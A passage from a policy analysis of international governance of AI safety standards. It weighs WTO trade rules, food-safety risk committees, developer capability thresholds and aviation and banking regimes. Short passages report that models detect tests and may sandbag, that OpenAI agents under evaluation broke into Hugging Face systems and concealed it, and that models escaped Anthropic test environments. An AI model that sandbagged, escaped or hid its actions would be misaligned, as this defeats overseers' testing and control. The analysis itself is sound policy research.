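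*US–Tuna II* (2012) concerned American rules on "dolphin-safe" labels for tuna. Mexico said that the United States should have used the definition in a regional dolphin conservation agreement. The Appellate Body disagreed, because a country could join that agreement only if the existing parties decided by consensus to invite it. According to Azevedo, an invitation would have been acceptable if it "occurred automatically" once a country expressed interest. The Appellate Body also held that a body must have recognised activities in standardisation, so WTO members must at least have reason to know that it is developing international standards.

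In the tuna case, the Appellate Body used the committee's six principles to interpret the treaty, although they were not part of its text. One principle calls for procedures that seek consensus. It is unclear how much this weakens the sardines ruling, but a government that had lost a close vote on an AI standard would certainly raise the point.

ISO and IEC would probably qualify under these rulings. Their AI committee had 40 participating members and 25 observers when Azevedo wrote, although few came from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia. The EU's Code of Practice would probably not qualify, since the EU organised the drafting under its own law. A text by a small group of governments that admitted new members only by invitation would probably not qualify either. Such a group might write a much stricter text than ISO could, but Article 2.4 would not oblige other countries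 to use it.

Because the treaty names no standards body, governments can also take their proposals to whichever one suits them. Azevedo describes China's efforts to move work to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency where China has more influence and which had published over 100 AI standards by 2024. If that agency and ISO adopted conflicting tests, both could be "relevant international standards", and a regulator could choose between them, which food regulators can rarely do.

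### Most advanced AI crosses borders as a service

The TBT Agreement applies to goods. In the discussion paper *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, Benifei (2026), a member of the European Parliament, points out that AI affects trade in goods, services and data. An imported robot with a model inside it is plainly a good. A user in Brazil who sends a question to a model in an American data centre is probably buying a service, which falls under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). A model whose weights anyone can download is harder to classify, because WTO members have never agreed whether software without a physical carrier is a good or a service.

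GATS gives international standards much less weight. Article VI:4 required governments to negotiate rules to stop technical standards and licensing from becoming unnecessary barriers to trade in services. They have not completed rules for all WTO members, but more than 60 members, including the United States, the EU and China, agreed on a set among themselves in 2021. Those rules encourage regulators to use technical standards developed through open and transparent processes, but do not require them to follow any particular standard.

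Until members finish the rules, Article VI:5 applies. It prohibits some needlessly burdensome standards, but only in sectors a government has promised to open, and only if other members could not reasonably have expected the standard when the government made that promise. A tribunal must also take account of international standards that the government applies. This helps a government that already follows ISO standards, but it does not oblige other governments to adopt them.

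Many governments promised to open "computer and related services" in the 1990s, when nobody was selling access to a language model. They may still be bound, even though they did not foresee such a service. In a 2005 case brought by Antigua, the WTO's Appellate Body held that the United States had opened its market to online gambling through a general commitment on recreational services, although the United States said it had never meant to. The Appellate Body treated the American ban on remote betting as a limit of zero on the number of suppliers, which breached the commitment.

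### Digital trade agreements

Some newer trade agreements mention AI directly. Azevedo counted five by 2024. Singapore has one each with Australia, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and a joint one with Chile and New Zealand. The fifth is between the United Kingdom and New Zealand. Most of their AI clauses encourage the parties to cooperate on frameworks for trustworthy and safe AI. These clauses don't set a level of safety, and a government could meet them by attending meetings about such frameworks.

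Trade rules about source code have more force. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, bars governments from demanding the source code of mass-market software as a condition of sale. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada extends this to algorithms, but lets regulators demand access for a specific investigation or inspection. A safety regulator that wanted to examine every advanced model before release might have to show that a routine check is a specific inspection. It is also unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, count as source code.

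In July 2024, negotiators from about 90 WTO members settled the text of a wider agreement on electronic commerce. The agreement avoids the problem by leaving out source code. According to Azevedo, it does not define the "electronic means" of trade it covers, so it may or may not apply to AI.

### AI laws in the TBT Committee

Governments already notify the TBT Committee of AI rules, although the legal questions are unresolved. They must notify it of draft rules that may significantly affect trade and do not follow an international standard. Azevedo counted about 500 notifications on digital products by July 2024. The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021, under a heading for information technology. Kenya notified a code of practice for AI under the customs code for electrical machinery.

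Other governments can then question a measure by raising a "specific trade concern". Azevedo found 51 on digital products, about one for every ten notifications. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements*, left out rules dealing only with hardware and found 47 by the summer of 2025, more than half of them from 2020 or later. China had to answer 19, the EU 16 and the United States three. The United States raised the most, with 25, and small developing countries hardly took part.

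China raised the AI Act in March 2022 and made eight points, including that the definition of an AI system was too broad and that market inspectors should not be able to see source code. The EU replied that its definition drew on one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and that inspectors would have to give reasons before seeing any code. In later meetings China questioned the conformity checks and the size of the fines. The EU explained its draft each time, but Lachmann finds little sign that it changed anything in response, and the definition in the final Act is still broad.

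The EU did not argue that the treaty excludes AI. Lachmann reports that governments used to raise such objections in digital cases but have recently stopped. This makes the committee a more useful forum, but it does not settle whether the treaty applies, since a government can discuss a measure there and still deny in a later dispute that the treaty covers it.

Some of these discussions make no progress. By November 2025, governments had raised China's cybersecurity law 26 times since 2017 and its encryption law 27 times, often repeating earlier statements. The committee took up 79 trade concerns of all kinds in November 2026, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). The committee does not systematically track which concerns governments resolve, but its parent body, the Goods Council, does. The WTO's *Goods Council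 agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026) reports that 35% of 241 concerns there were fully or partly resolved.

### A worked dispute

Suppose ISO and IEC adopt a test with a pass mark, which they have not yet done. The tester sends a model a fixed set of requests for help with making a pathogen, and the model passes if it gives usable help with no more than 5% of them. A country bars every model above a capability threshold unless it scores 1% or less on the same test. An American model scores 3%.

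The developer cannot bring a WTO case, but the US government can. Its route depends on how the model reaches the country.

| How the model arrives | Treaty | Main difficulty for the United States | Main difficulty for the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a robot or other device | TBT Agreement | Proving that 5% would achieve the country's objective | Showing that the stricter limit adds protection |
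| As an online service | GATS | Finding a commitment that covers AI | Proving an exception if there is a breach |
| As downloadable weights | Unsettled | Establishing which treaty applies | The same |
| Not at all, because the developer uses it only at home | None | No trade to complain about | No power over the model |

If the model comes inside a robot, the United States would begin with Article 2.4. The country would reply that it had used the ISO test as a basis and changed only the pass mark. If that defence failed, the United States would still have to prove that a 5% limit was effective and appropriate for the country's objective. Much would depend on how a panel described that objective. A 5% limit by definition cannot achieve the objective of keeping harmful answers below 1%, but the United States could argue that it is enough to prevent biological attacks. The treaty's preamble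 favours the country because it recognises a government's right to protect health at the level it considers appropriate.

The dispute under Article 2.2 would probably be harder. The United States would have to propose a less restrictive measure that protects people equally well, such as checking the identity of users who ask about dangerous biology. The two sides would also dispute how much the lower limit helps. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 78% chance of getting at least one usable answer from a model that helps 3% of the time (1 − 0.97⁵⁰), and a 39% chance from one that helps 1% of the time. After 200 attempts, the chance is over 99% at the 3% rate and 87% at the 1% rate. The stricter limit would therefore halve the risk from a casual attacker but do much less against a persistent one. A country that had never tested models itself would struggle to answer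 this point.

The threshold itself could be challenged as discriminatory. In 2012 the Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, because the ban left menthol cigarettes, mostly American, on sale. If a country set its threshold just above the ability of its best domestic model, only foreign models would need the test. The country could defend that threshold by showing that dangerous abilities appear at that level. A threshold based on the developer's revenue would be much harder to justify.

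For an online service, the United States would need to show that the country had promised to open the relevant sector. It could then argue that the rule kept out foreign suppliers, treated them worse than local ones, or breached Article VI:5. The country would answer that it had set a quality requirement, not a quota, and that the same test applied to everyone. If the country lost on those points, it could still rely on the GATS exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health, but it would have to prove that the exception applied. The United States relied on a similar exception, for public morals, in the gambling case. The Appellate Body accepted that the American laws were necessary but found that the United States had not shown that they applied equally to American companies taking remote bets on horse races.

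### What the security exceptions would do

A government might prefer to call the rule a security measure. The GATS security exception lets it take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain situations, such as war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine held, under the matching exception for goods, that tribunals may check whether such an emergency exists. If one does, they leave the government wide freedom to decide what action is necessary. General concern about a powerful model would probably not count as an emergency, though a wave of AI-assisted attacks by a hostile state might.

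Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement lists national security as a legitimate objective, so a security rule must still be no more trade-restrictive than necessary. India once told the TBT Committee that its security measures fell outside the agreement, and the United States pointed to the wording of Article 2.2 in response. No ruling has settled whether the broader security exception for goods also covers TBT claims. Lachmann finds that national security has informally become close to an exception in the committee, because governments that invoke it largely stop discussing the measure.

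The United States would contradict its own position if it challenged another government's security defence. It maintains that each government alone decides what its security requires, and it rejected the rulings of panels that disagreed in 2022 in disputes over its steel and aluminium tariffs.

On the evidence in this example, the country would have a good chance of winning under the TBT Agreement and a less certain one under GATS. Winning might not matter much, because the WTO has no working appeal court and the United States has not joined the arbitration arrangement that replaces it for some members. The United States could also skip the case and impose tariffs. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory towards American technology companies.

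### Should governments link AI standards to trade?

Azevedo sees promise in the WTO because it has 166 members, binding rules and a way to settle disputes, which other bodies working on AI lack. With a common standard, a developer could take one test and sell in many countries, and a government without its own testing laboratory could rely on the result. The WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) warns that conflicting AI rules would especially burden small firms. In its simulations, AI adds almost 14 percentage points to growth in world trade by 2040 if it spreads evenly and raises productivity strongly, and just under 7 if it does not. The gap comes from assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it does not measure the value of a common standard.

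A link could also help distinguish safety rules from rules about nationality. In June 2026, China told the WTO's services council that a draft EU cybersecurity law would breach GATS. According to the Xinhua report *中方在世贸组织就欧盟《网络安全法》修订草案和《工业加速器法案》提出严重关切* (焦, 2026), China objected that the EU could label a whole country a cybersecurity concern because of "non-technical" risks and then exclude its companies as high-risk suppliers. The EU may have sound reasons to distrust a supplier that answers to a foreign government, and no product test would reveal that danger. But when the concern is what a model can do, a shared test would make it easier to tell a real safety rule from a disguised ban.

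As with food, the drawback is that a pass mark in an ISO standard would put pressure mainly on cautious governments, because exporters rarely complain about lax rules. The pressure would be worse in AI if the standard became outdated. ISO may take five years to review a standard, and a test that was demanding when it was written could become easy or irrelevant long before then. The "ineffective or inappropriate" exception should protect a government that goes beyond the standard, but the government would have to be willing to argue its case. The EU kept the AI Act largely intact under Chinese questioning, while a small country that depends on American cloud services might drop a stricter rule at the first complaint.

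Governments could get much of the benefit of an international standard without agreeing on a common pass mark. If they agreed on how to run a test and accepted each other's results, developers would not have to repeat it in every market, and each government could still set its own pass mark. The TBT Agreement already encourages governments to accept foreign test results. The risk to strict governments comes mostly from including a pass mark in the standard.

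Neither version would apply to a model that never crosses a border. A developer can use its most capable system inside the company for months before selling it, or never sell it at all, and a government can build one for its own use. Food does most of its harm after it is sold, so a trade rule covers much of the danger. The models that got out of Anthropic's test environments and into other organisations' systems did so during testing, when there was no import for another government to refuse.

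## Does AI have anything like the food risk assessment committees?

No international body examines an AI model, estimates the harm it could do and recommends a limit to governments, as JECFA and JMPR do for chemicals in food. Two panels of scientists summarise research on AI for governments, and a network of government institutes works on how to test models, but none of them has the job of recommending limits.

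### Two panels and a network

The 30 countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, and 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio produced the first edition in January 2025. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), has 93 authors and warns that testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models more often detect that they are in a test. It also says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after failing to rule out that the models could help novices make biological weapons.

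The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN panel, in August 2025. Its 40 members come from all five UN regional groups and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, as JECFA's scientists do. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The UN panel's preliminary report (2026), written in about three months, concludes that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It points out that the companies being evaluated largely design the evaluations, and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

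The UN panel can also publish short briefs between reports. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes the first, which came out in September. The brief concerns an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of human control, but it did not treat the uncertainty about that risk as reassuring.

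The two panels are not fully independent. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and at least three more members of the UN panel (Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) helped write the 2026 safety report. When the panels agree, governments should not count that as two separate opinions.

The third group does test models. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which coordinates the network this year, lists ten members in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, though two of the UN panel's experts are Chinese.

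The network has run at least three joint tests. The first was in November 2024. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The third, from July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using tools. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) reports that it covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). All three were meant to improve testing methods, according to AISI, so they were more like laboratories calibrating their instruments than JECFA judging a drug.

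In July 2026 the network finished its first guidance document, on automated tests of language models. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes these tests as using repeatable methods and scoring each answer without direct human judgement. The guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability, and record and debug a test, but not what score would be acceptable.

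| Body | Task | Who does the work | Evidence | Recommends a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JECFA | Assess particular substances | Scientists in a personal capacity | Mostly companies' unpublished studies | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarise research on AI risks | 93 authors | Mostly existing research | No |
| UN panel | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts each year | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Existing research | No |
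| Institute network | Improve and compare testing methods | Ten governmental members | Members' own tests | No, only methods |

The UN panel's mandate probably prevents it from recommending limits. The General Assembly asked for a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and that draws on existing research. The panel can tell governments that the evidence on biological misuse is thin, but it has no mandate to commission a trial or tell them where to set a threshold. Its mandate also excludes military uses of AI.

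JECFA and the AI panels both rely on information from companies, but JECFA has more leverage to get it. Exporters want Codex limits, and a manufacturer that submits no studies is unlikely to get one. JECFA could therefore refuse to set an acceptable daily intake (ADI) for ractopamine until it had better studies. An AI developer needs nothing from either panel before it releases a model, so it has less reason to submit data.

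### How independent are they?

The institutes in the network work for governments, and some openly represent national interests. The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST. It will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for good measurement, according to NIST (2026). In food safety, national delegations to Codex represent their countries' interests, while the scientists in JECFA are supposed to set those interests aside.

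Members of the UN panel promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. But Ahmed (2026) alleges in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel's report lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. As with JMPR and glyphosate, such ties do not show that anyone softened a finding, but they make the findings easier to dismiss.

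Governments also pose a risk. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific bodies of this kind lose authority unless they are both free from political influence and attuned to political realities. This is easier for JECFA because a narrow question, such as how much of a drug is left in a pig's kidney, leaves less room for politics than a broad one about the risks of AI.

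### No agreed dose

JECFA's method needs a dose that has no effect, a safety factor and an estimate of how much people consume. All three are difficult to copy for AI.

A toxicologist can give each group of rats a measured amount of a drug. For AI, the dose might be the number of questions a person asks, the hours spent with a model, the model's score on a test or the computing power used to train it. Nobody has shown that any of these reliably predicts harm. Developers often measure "uplift" instead, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. But uplift is an effect, and setting a limit also requires a measurable quantity that produces it.

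*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that is the closest thing to a dose-response study. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants in both groups worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

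| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily be due to chance, and the difference in growing cells narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit.

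Within the AI group, people who used the models more were not measurably more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against "a simple dose-response relationship". The evidence is weak because participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. A real dose-response study would assign people different amounts of help, or models of different strength.

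The trial's main weakness is low statistical power, the same problem EFSA found in the ractopamine study. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but hardly anyone finished. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. All of them were novices, so the result is little evidence of how much AI would help a trained biologist. The models tested are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst case.

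The trial's funding also has a parallel in food. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

A committee like JECFA could not set a limit from this trial, because failing to find an effect in a small study does not establish a level at which there is no effect. The committee could reasonably conclude that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, which is a useful correction to the impression given by high scores on biology tests.

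### Exposure depends on users and safeguards

People eat fairly predictable amounts of meat and apples, so JMPR can estimate how much pesticide they take in. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the UN panel, but average use is almost no help in estimating the worst misuse. If one user in ten million wanted to make a weapon, that would be about 100 people, and the risk would depend on what they managed to get from the model. The ractopamine dispute raised a similar problem about people who eat large amounts of kidney, but with AI almost all the risk comes from the unusual users.

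The same model can also be more or less dangerous depending on the system around it. A filter may stop it from answering a question, while access to a web browser or a company's network may let it do more damage. The UN panel therefore argues that evaluators should assess the whole system, including tools, environment and users. Safeguards work less well in languages with little training data. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer can do almost nothing about it. A limit on a downloadable model would therefore have to allow for any changes users might make, whereas a residue limit applies to the kidney as sold.

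Ordinary test scores do not show how safeguards fail. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide what it does reliably. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants. Most people find the questions easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers tested 18 models and sampled six answers to each question.

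The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. Their best-case score was 100%, because they would get at least one of the 16 answers right in every group.

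If mistakes were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The measured figure is much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in particular questions. A safety evaluator who happens to leave out those questions could see a nearly perfect record. These percentages are not error rates for everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that some model had already got wrong.

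To decide whether a model can do something dangerous, regulators need to know its best performance, since an attacker can keep trying. To decide whether a safeguard is good enough, they need to know how often it fails under repeated and slightly altered requests. *Humanity's First Exam* did not test safeguards, but there is no obvious reason to expect models to refuse more reliably than they count mugs. Unreliable performance can also make misuse harder. In the biology trial, the models often produced incorrect genetic sequences, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

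### Models change, and may behave differently in a test

Ractopamine is still the same molecule that JECFA first assessed in the early 1990s, but AI models can be replaced within months. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions in July 2026 and published results for 18 models in November. Sixteen of those models came out after the questions were finished, and in the meantime the provider of one model used to select the questions had withdrawn it. An assessment of an AI model that took as long to appear as JMPR's report on its 2024 meeting would often describe a product no longer on sale.

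Newer models are usually also more capable. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months, a rate equal to a threefold to eightfold increase per year. Nobody knows whether danger grows in proportion to task length, but if it did, the increase would offset a safety factor of 10 in roughly 13 to 23 months.

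Some AI models can detect when they are being tested, and the UN panel warns that a model could hold back on a test of dangerous abilities, either because a person instructed it to or without any instruction. A low score could then mean that the model lacks the ability or that it did not use it. Food chemists don't have this problem, because the amount of a drug in a pig's kidney doesn't depend on whether a laboratory is testing it.

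To check, researchers can read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, though this may not reflect how it reached the answer. They can also train a classifier on the model's internal activity to estimate whether it is being honest. If a model's weights are secret, outsiders can use the second method only if the developer gives them much deeper access than customers normally get.

The institutes have not even settled whether evaluations should use a "risk model", a theory of how the ability being measured could lead to real harm. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members agreed on eight principles, including that evaluators should define their purpose in advance and report their uncertainty, but they left the question of risk models open, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Some evaluations, such as public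 benchmarks, are not meant to measure risk. But without a risk model, a test score cannot support a limit, just as a residue measurement cannot show whether food is safe without toxicology.

### How developers set capability thresholds

Without an outside body, developers set capability thresholds themselves. A company typically describes a way its model could contribute to a disaster, decides what ability the model would need, and chooses tests for that ability. If the model comes too close to the threshold, the company adds safeguards or restricts access.

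A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a model that is now long out of date, describes a test in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons and graders scored the plans. People who had only the internet averaged 25%, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%.

1. The uplift is 63 ÷ 25, or about 2.5.
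2. Anthropic had judged that uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk.
3. The result was below the lower figure, but each average had a margin of 13 percentage points. Taking both margins at their extremes, the uplift could have been anywhere from 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) to 6.3 (76 ÷ 12).
4. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

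This is the same kind of reasoning as JECFA's, and acting on the uncertainty was sensible. But the test measured written plans, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that help with a written plan may not lead to success in a laboratory. Anthropic also set the figures of 2.8 and 5 itself. JECFA's safety factors are conventions too, but JECFA applies them to every manufacturer and has no product to sell. Another AI company could choose different figures or a different test, and both companies could truthfully report that their models were within their own thresholds.

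The UN panel found in July 2026 that developers still define these thresholds without standardised evaluation or outside verification. The EU's AI Office can challenge a developer's choice under the Code of Practice. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House has completed a framework for testing how well advanced models can hack, but that the framework is voluntary.

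Anthropic and OpenAI are also expanding their work with independent evaluators, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), though there are doubts about the evaluators' independence and the science. More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories want no AI company to own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on what it finds. They also want several organisations to work at each company and to be free to disagree in public.

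These conditions would make the checking more honest, but they would not supply a threshold. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) describes the remaining problem in its title. An evaluator working on site with full access to the model can report that uplift is 2.5, but has only the company's own threshold to compare it with.

### Should a standing body recommend thresholds?

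One argument for such a body is that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves, as the UN panel reports. Some developing countries wanted a Codex limit for zilpaterol for the same reason, even though they banned the drug. A common threshold would also apply to every developer, whereas a company that now sets itself a strict threshold may lose customers to a competitor that does not.

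If the body recommended a specific number, critics could challenge it, as EFSA did with the acceptable daily intake for ractopamine. Currently, if a scientist thinks Anthropic's figure of 2.8 should have been 1.5, there is no forum in which Anthropic has to answer. The body would not have to know what level is safe, because a capability threshold only triggers stronger safeguards, and justifying a precaution takes less evidence than declaring a product harmless.

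Those who think the science is not ready can point to statements by the scientists themselves. The UN panel lists the malicious use of biology among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. When the report came out, Bengio said that science currently "cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). If an official committee published a number that was really a guess, developers and trade tribunals might treat it as a measurement.

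Secrecy is another obstacle. A full account of how a model helped someone plan a biological attack could itself be dangerous. Canada's AI safety institute recommends being open about methods while withholding such sensitive details. That is reasonable, but it would make an assessment harder for outsiders to challenge.

These objections are convincing against an AI equivalent of the ADI, a level that a committee declares safe, but less convincing against the rest of what JECFA does. JECFA takes one product at a time, asks for the data, publishes its reasoning and sometimes declines to give a number. This work does not require a settled science of dose and response, and neither the two panels nor the network does it for individual AI models. A committee could start with hacking, where evaluators can let a model attack a copy of a real network and see whether it gets in. In biology, where nobody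 can safely test the final harm, the committee might decline for years to recommend a threshold.

JECFA's refusal to set an acceptable daily intake for ractopamine worked because the manufacturer wanted one and paid for more studies to get it. An AI developer that can already sell its model everywhere would have little reason to do the same, unless governments made an AI committee's assessment a condition of something the developer wanted.

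## Which institutional rules could make an AI standard stricter?

Civil aviation already makes safety oversight a condition of something companies want, because an airline can fly abroad only if other governments trust its home regulator. Bank supervisors have also agreed on minimum rules, which most large economies have put into law. These systems have more force than most international standards, but both have also failed in ways that matter for AI.

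### Civil aviation and the power to refuse flights

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards for aircraft, crews and the national authorities that oversee them. Its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, lets two-thirds of a 36-member council adopt a standard. The standard then takes effect unless a majority of member states register disapproval, usually within three months. A government that does not comply must notify ICAO of how its practice differs from the standard. ICAO therefore treats a government that does nothing as having accepted the standard, whereas Codex lets such a government ignore it.

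Under Article 33 of the convention, countries must recognise each other's aircraft certificates and pilot licences if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. If a country's rules are weaker than that, other countries can turn its aircraft away. Countries with stricter rules generally still have to accept foreign aircraft that meet only the minimum.

For decades hardly anyone checked whether governments applied the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). In January 1990, a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. In 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration began assessing whether countries whose airlines flew to the United States met ICAO standards, and found that many did not. ICAO began its own audits only after this large market had acted alone. It started with voluntary audits in 1996 and made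 them compulsory in 1999.

The FAA rates a country's aviation authority, not its airlines. If the authority falls short, the country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States. The FAA downgraded India in January 2014. India's cabinet approved 75 more inspectors that month, and the FAA restored the country's rating in April 2015.

ICAO cannot ground anyone, and its audits have found that countries on average implement only about 70% of the required oversight. The system also depends on a few regulators whose approvals everyone else accepts. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's employees, and other authorities largely relied on its judgement. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, two days before the FAA did. AI oversight built on the same principle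 would have a similar weakness, because the approvals that mattered most would come from the country with the leading developers.

### Banks that measured their own risk

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. It decides by consensus, and its texts have no legal force until members adopt them. But more than 100 countries eventually applied its 1988 agreement, which required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets.

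Market access also helped produce the Basel agreement on bank capital. In January 1987 American and British regulators announced a joint capital rule, which foreign banks might have had to meet to do business in New York and London. By the end of that year the other members of the Basel Committee, including Japan, had agreed on a common proposal. The Basel rules are minimums, and some governments exceed them. In 2014, for example, American regulators set a borrowing limit that required the largest banking groups to hold 5% capital, compared with 3% under Basel.

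The weakness was in how banks measured risk. From 2004 the Basel rules let supervisors allow large banks to use their own models. A bank with loans of 100 million euros needs 8 million in capital if the standard method counts the loans in full, but only 4 million if its own model counts them as 50 million. In 2013 the committee compared how large banks rated the same borrowers and found that differences between models could move a reported capital ratio of 10% by as much as two percentage points in either direction.

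In 2017 the committee added a lower limit on the total a bank calculates with its own models, set at 72.5% of the standard figure. The bank in the example would then need 5.8 million. The limit was due to start in 2022, but the European Union only began phasing it in in 2025, and Britain postponed it to 2027.

AI developers now set their own capability thresholds and often run their own tests, much as the banks used their own models. The Basel remedy would let developers keep their tests but add a common test that limits how lenient the results could be.

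### Votes, floors and the power to block

Majority voting makes a standard stricter only if the standard sets a minimum level of safety, so Codex's votes on growth promoters are poor evidence that majority voting has this effect.

Shipping offers better evidence. Early conventions of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, required governments to accept each amendment explicitly, which was so slow that some amendments never took effect. Under the 1974 convention on safety at sea, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The Montreal Protocol goes further by letting two-thirds of its parties, including majorities of both developing and developed countries, tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, even for parties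 that voted against the change. In practice the parties have decided by consensus, but a government that knows it can lose a vote has less to gain from holding out.

Consensus is especially risky for a list that needs regular updates. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate export controls on arms and on technology with military uses. The members decide by consensus, and other governments have accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists.

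But outvoting a major AI power could drive it away. The International Atomic Energy Agency deals with a similar problem by reserving 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology and electing the rest with regional balance. An AI body could guarantee seats to the countries with leading developers without giving any of them a veto. It could also state that its requirements are minimums that governments may exceed. That would not cancel obligations under trade law, but the standard would be harder to cite as the level of safety everyone had agreed was enough.

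### One named body or several?

The SPS Agreement made Codex the reference for food safety, while AI standards can come from several bodies. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) finds advantages in both arrangements. A central body has more political weight and costs less to take part in, which helps poorer countries and civil society groups. It can also prevent contradictory policies. Under the Montreal Protocol, for instance, governments encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes for chemicals that damage ozone, even though hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase them down until 2016.

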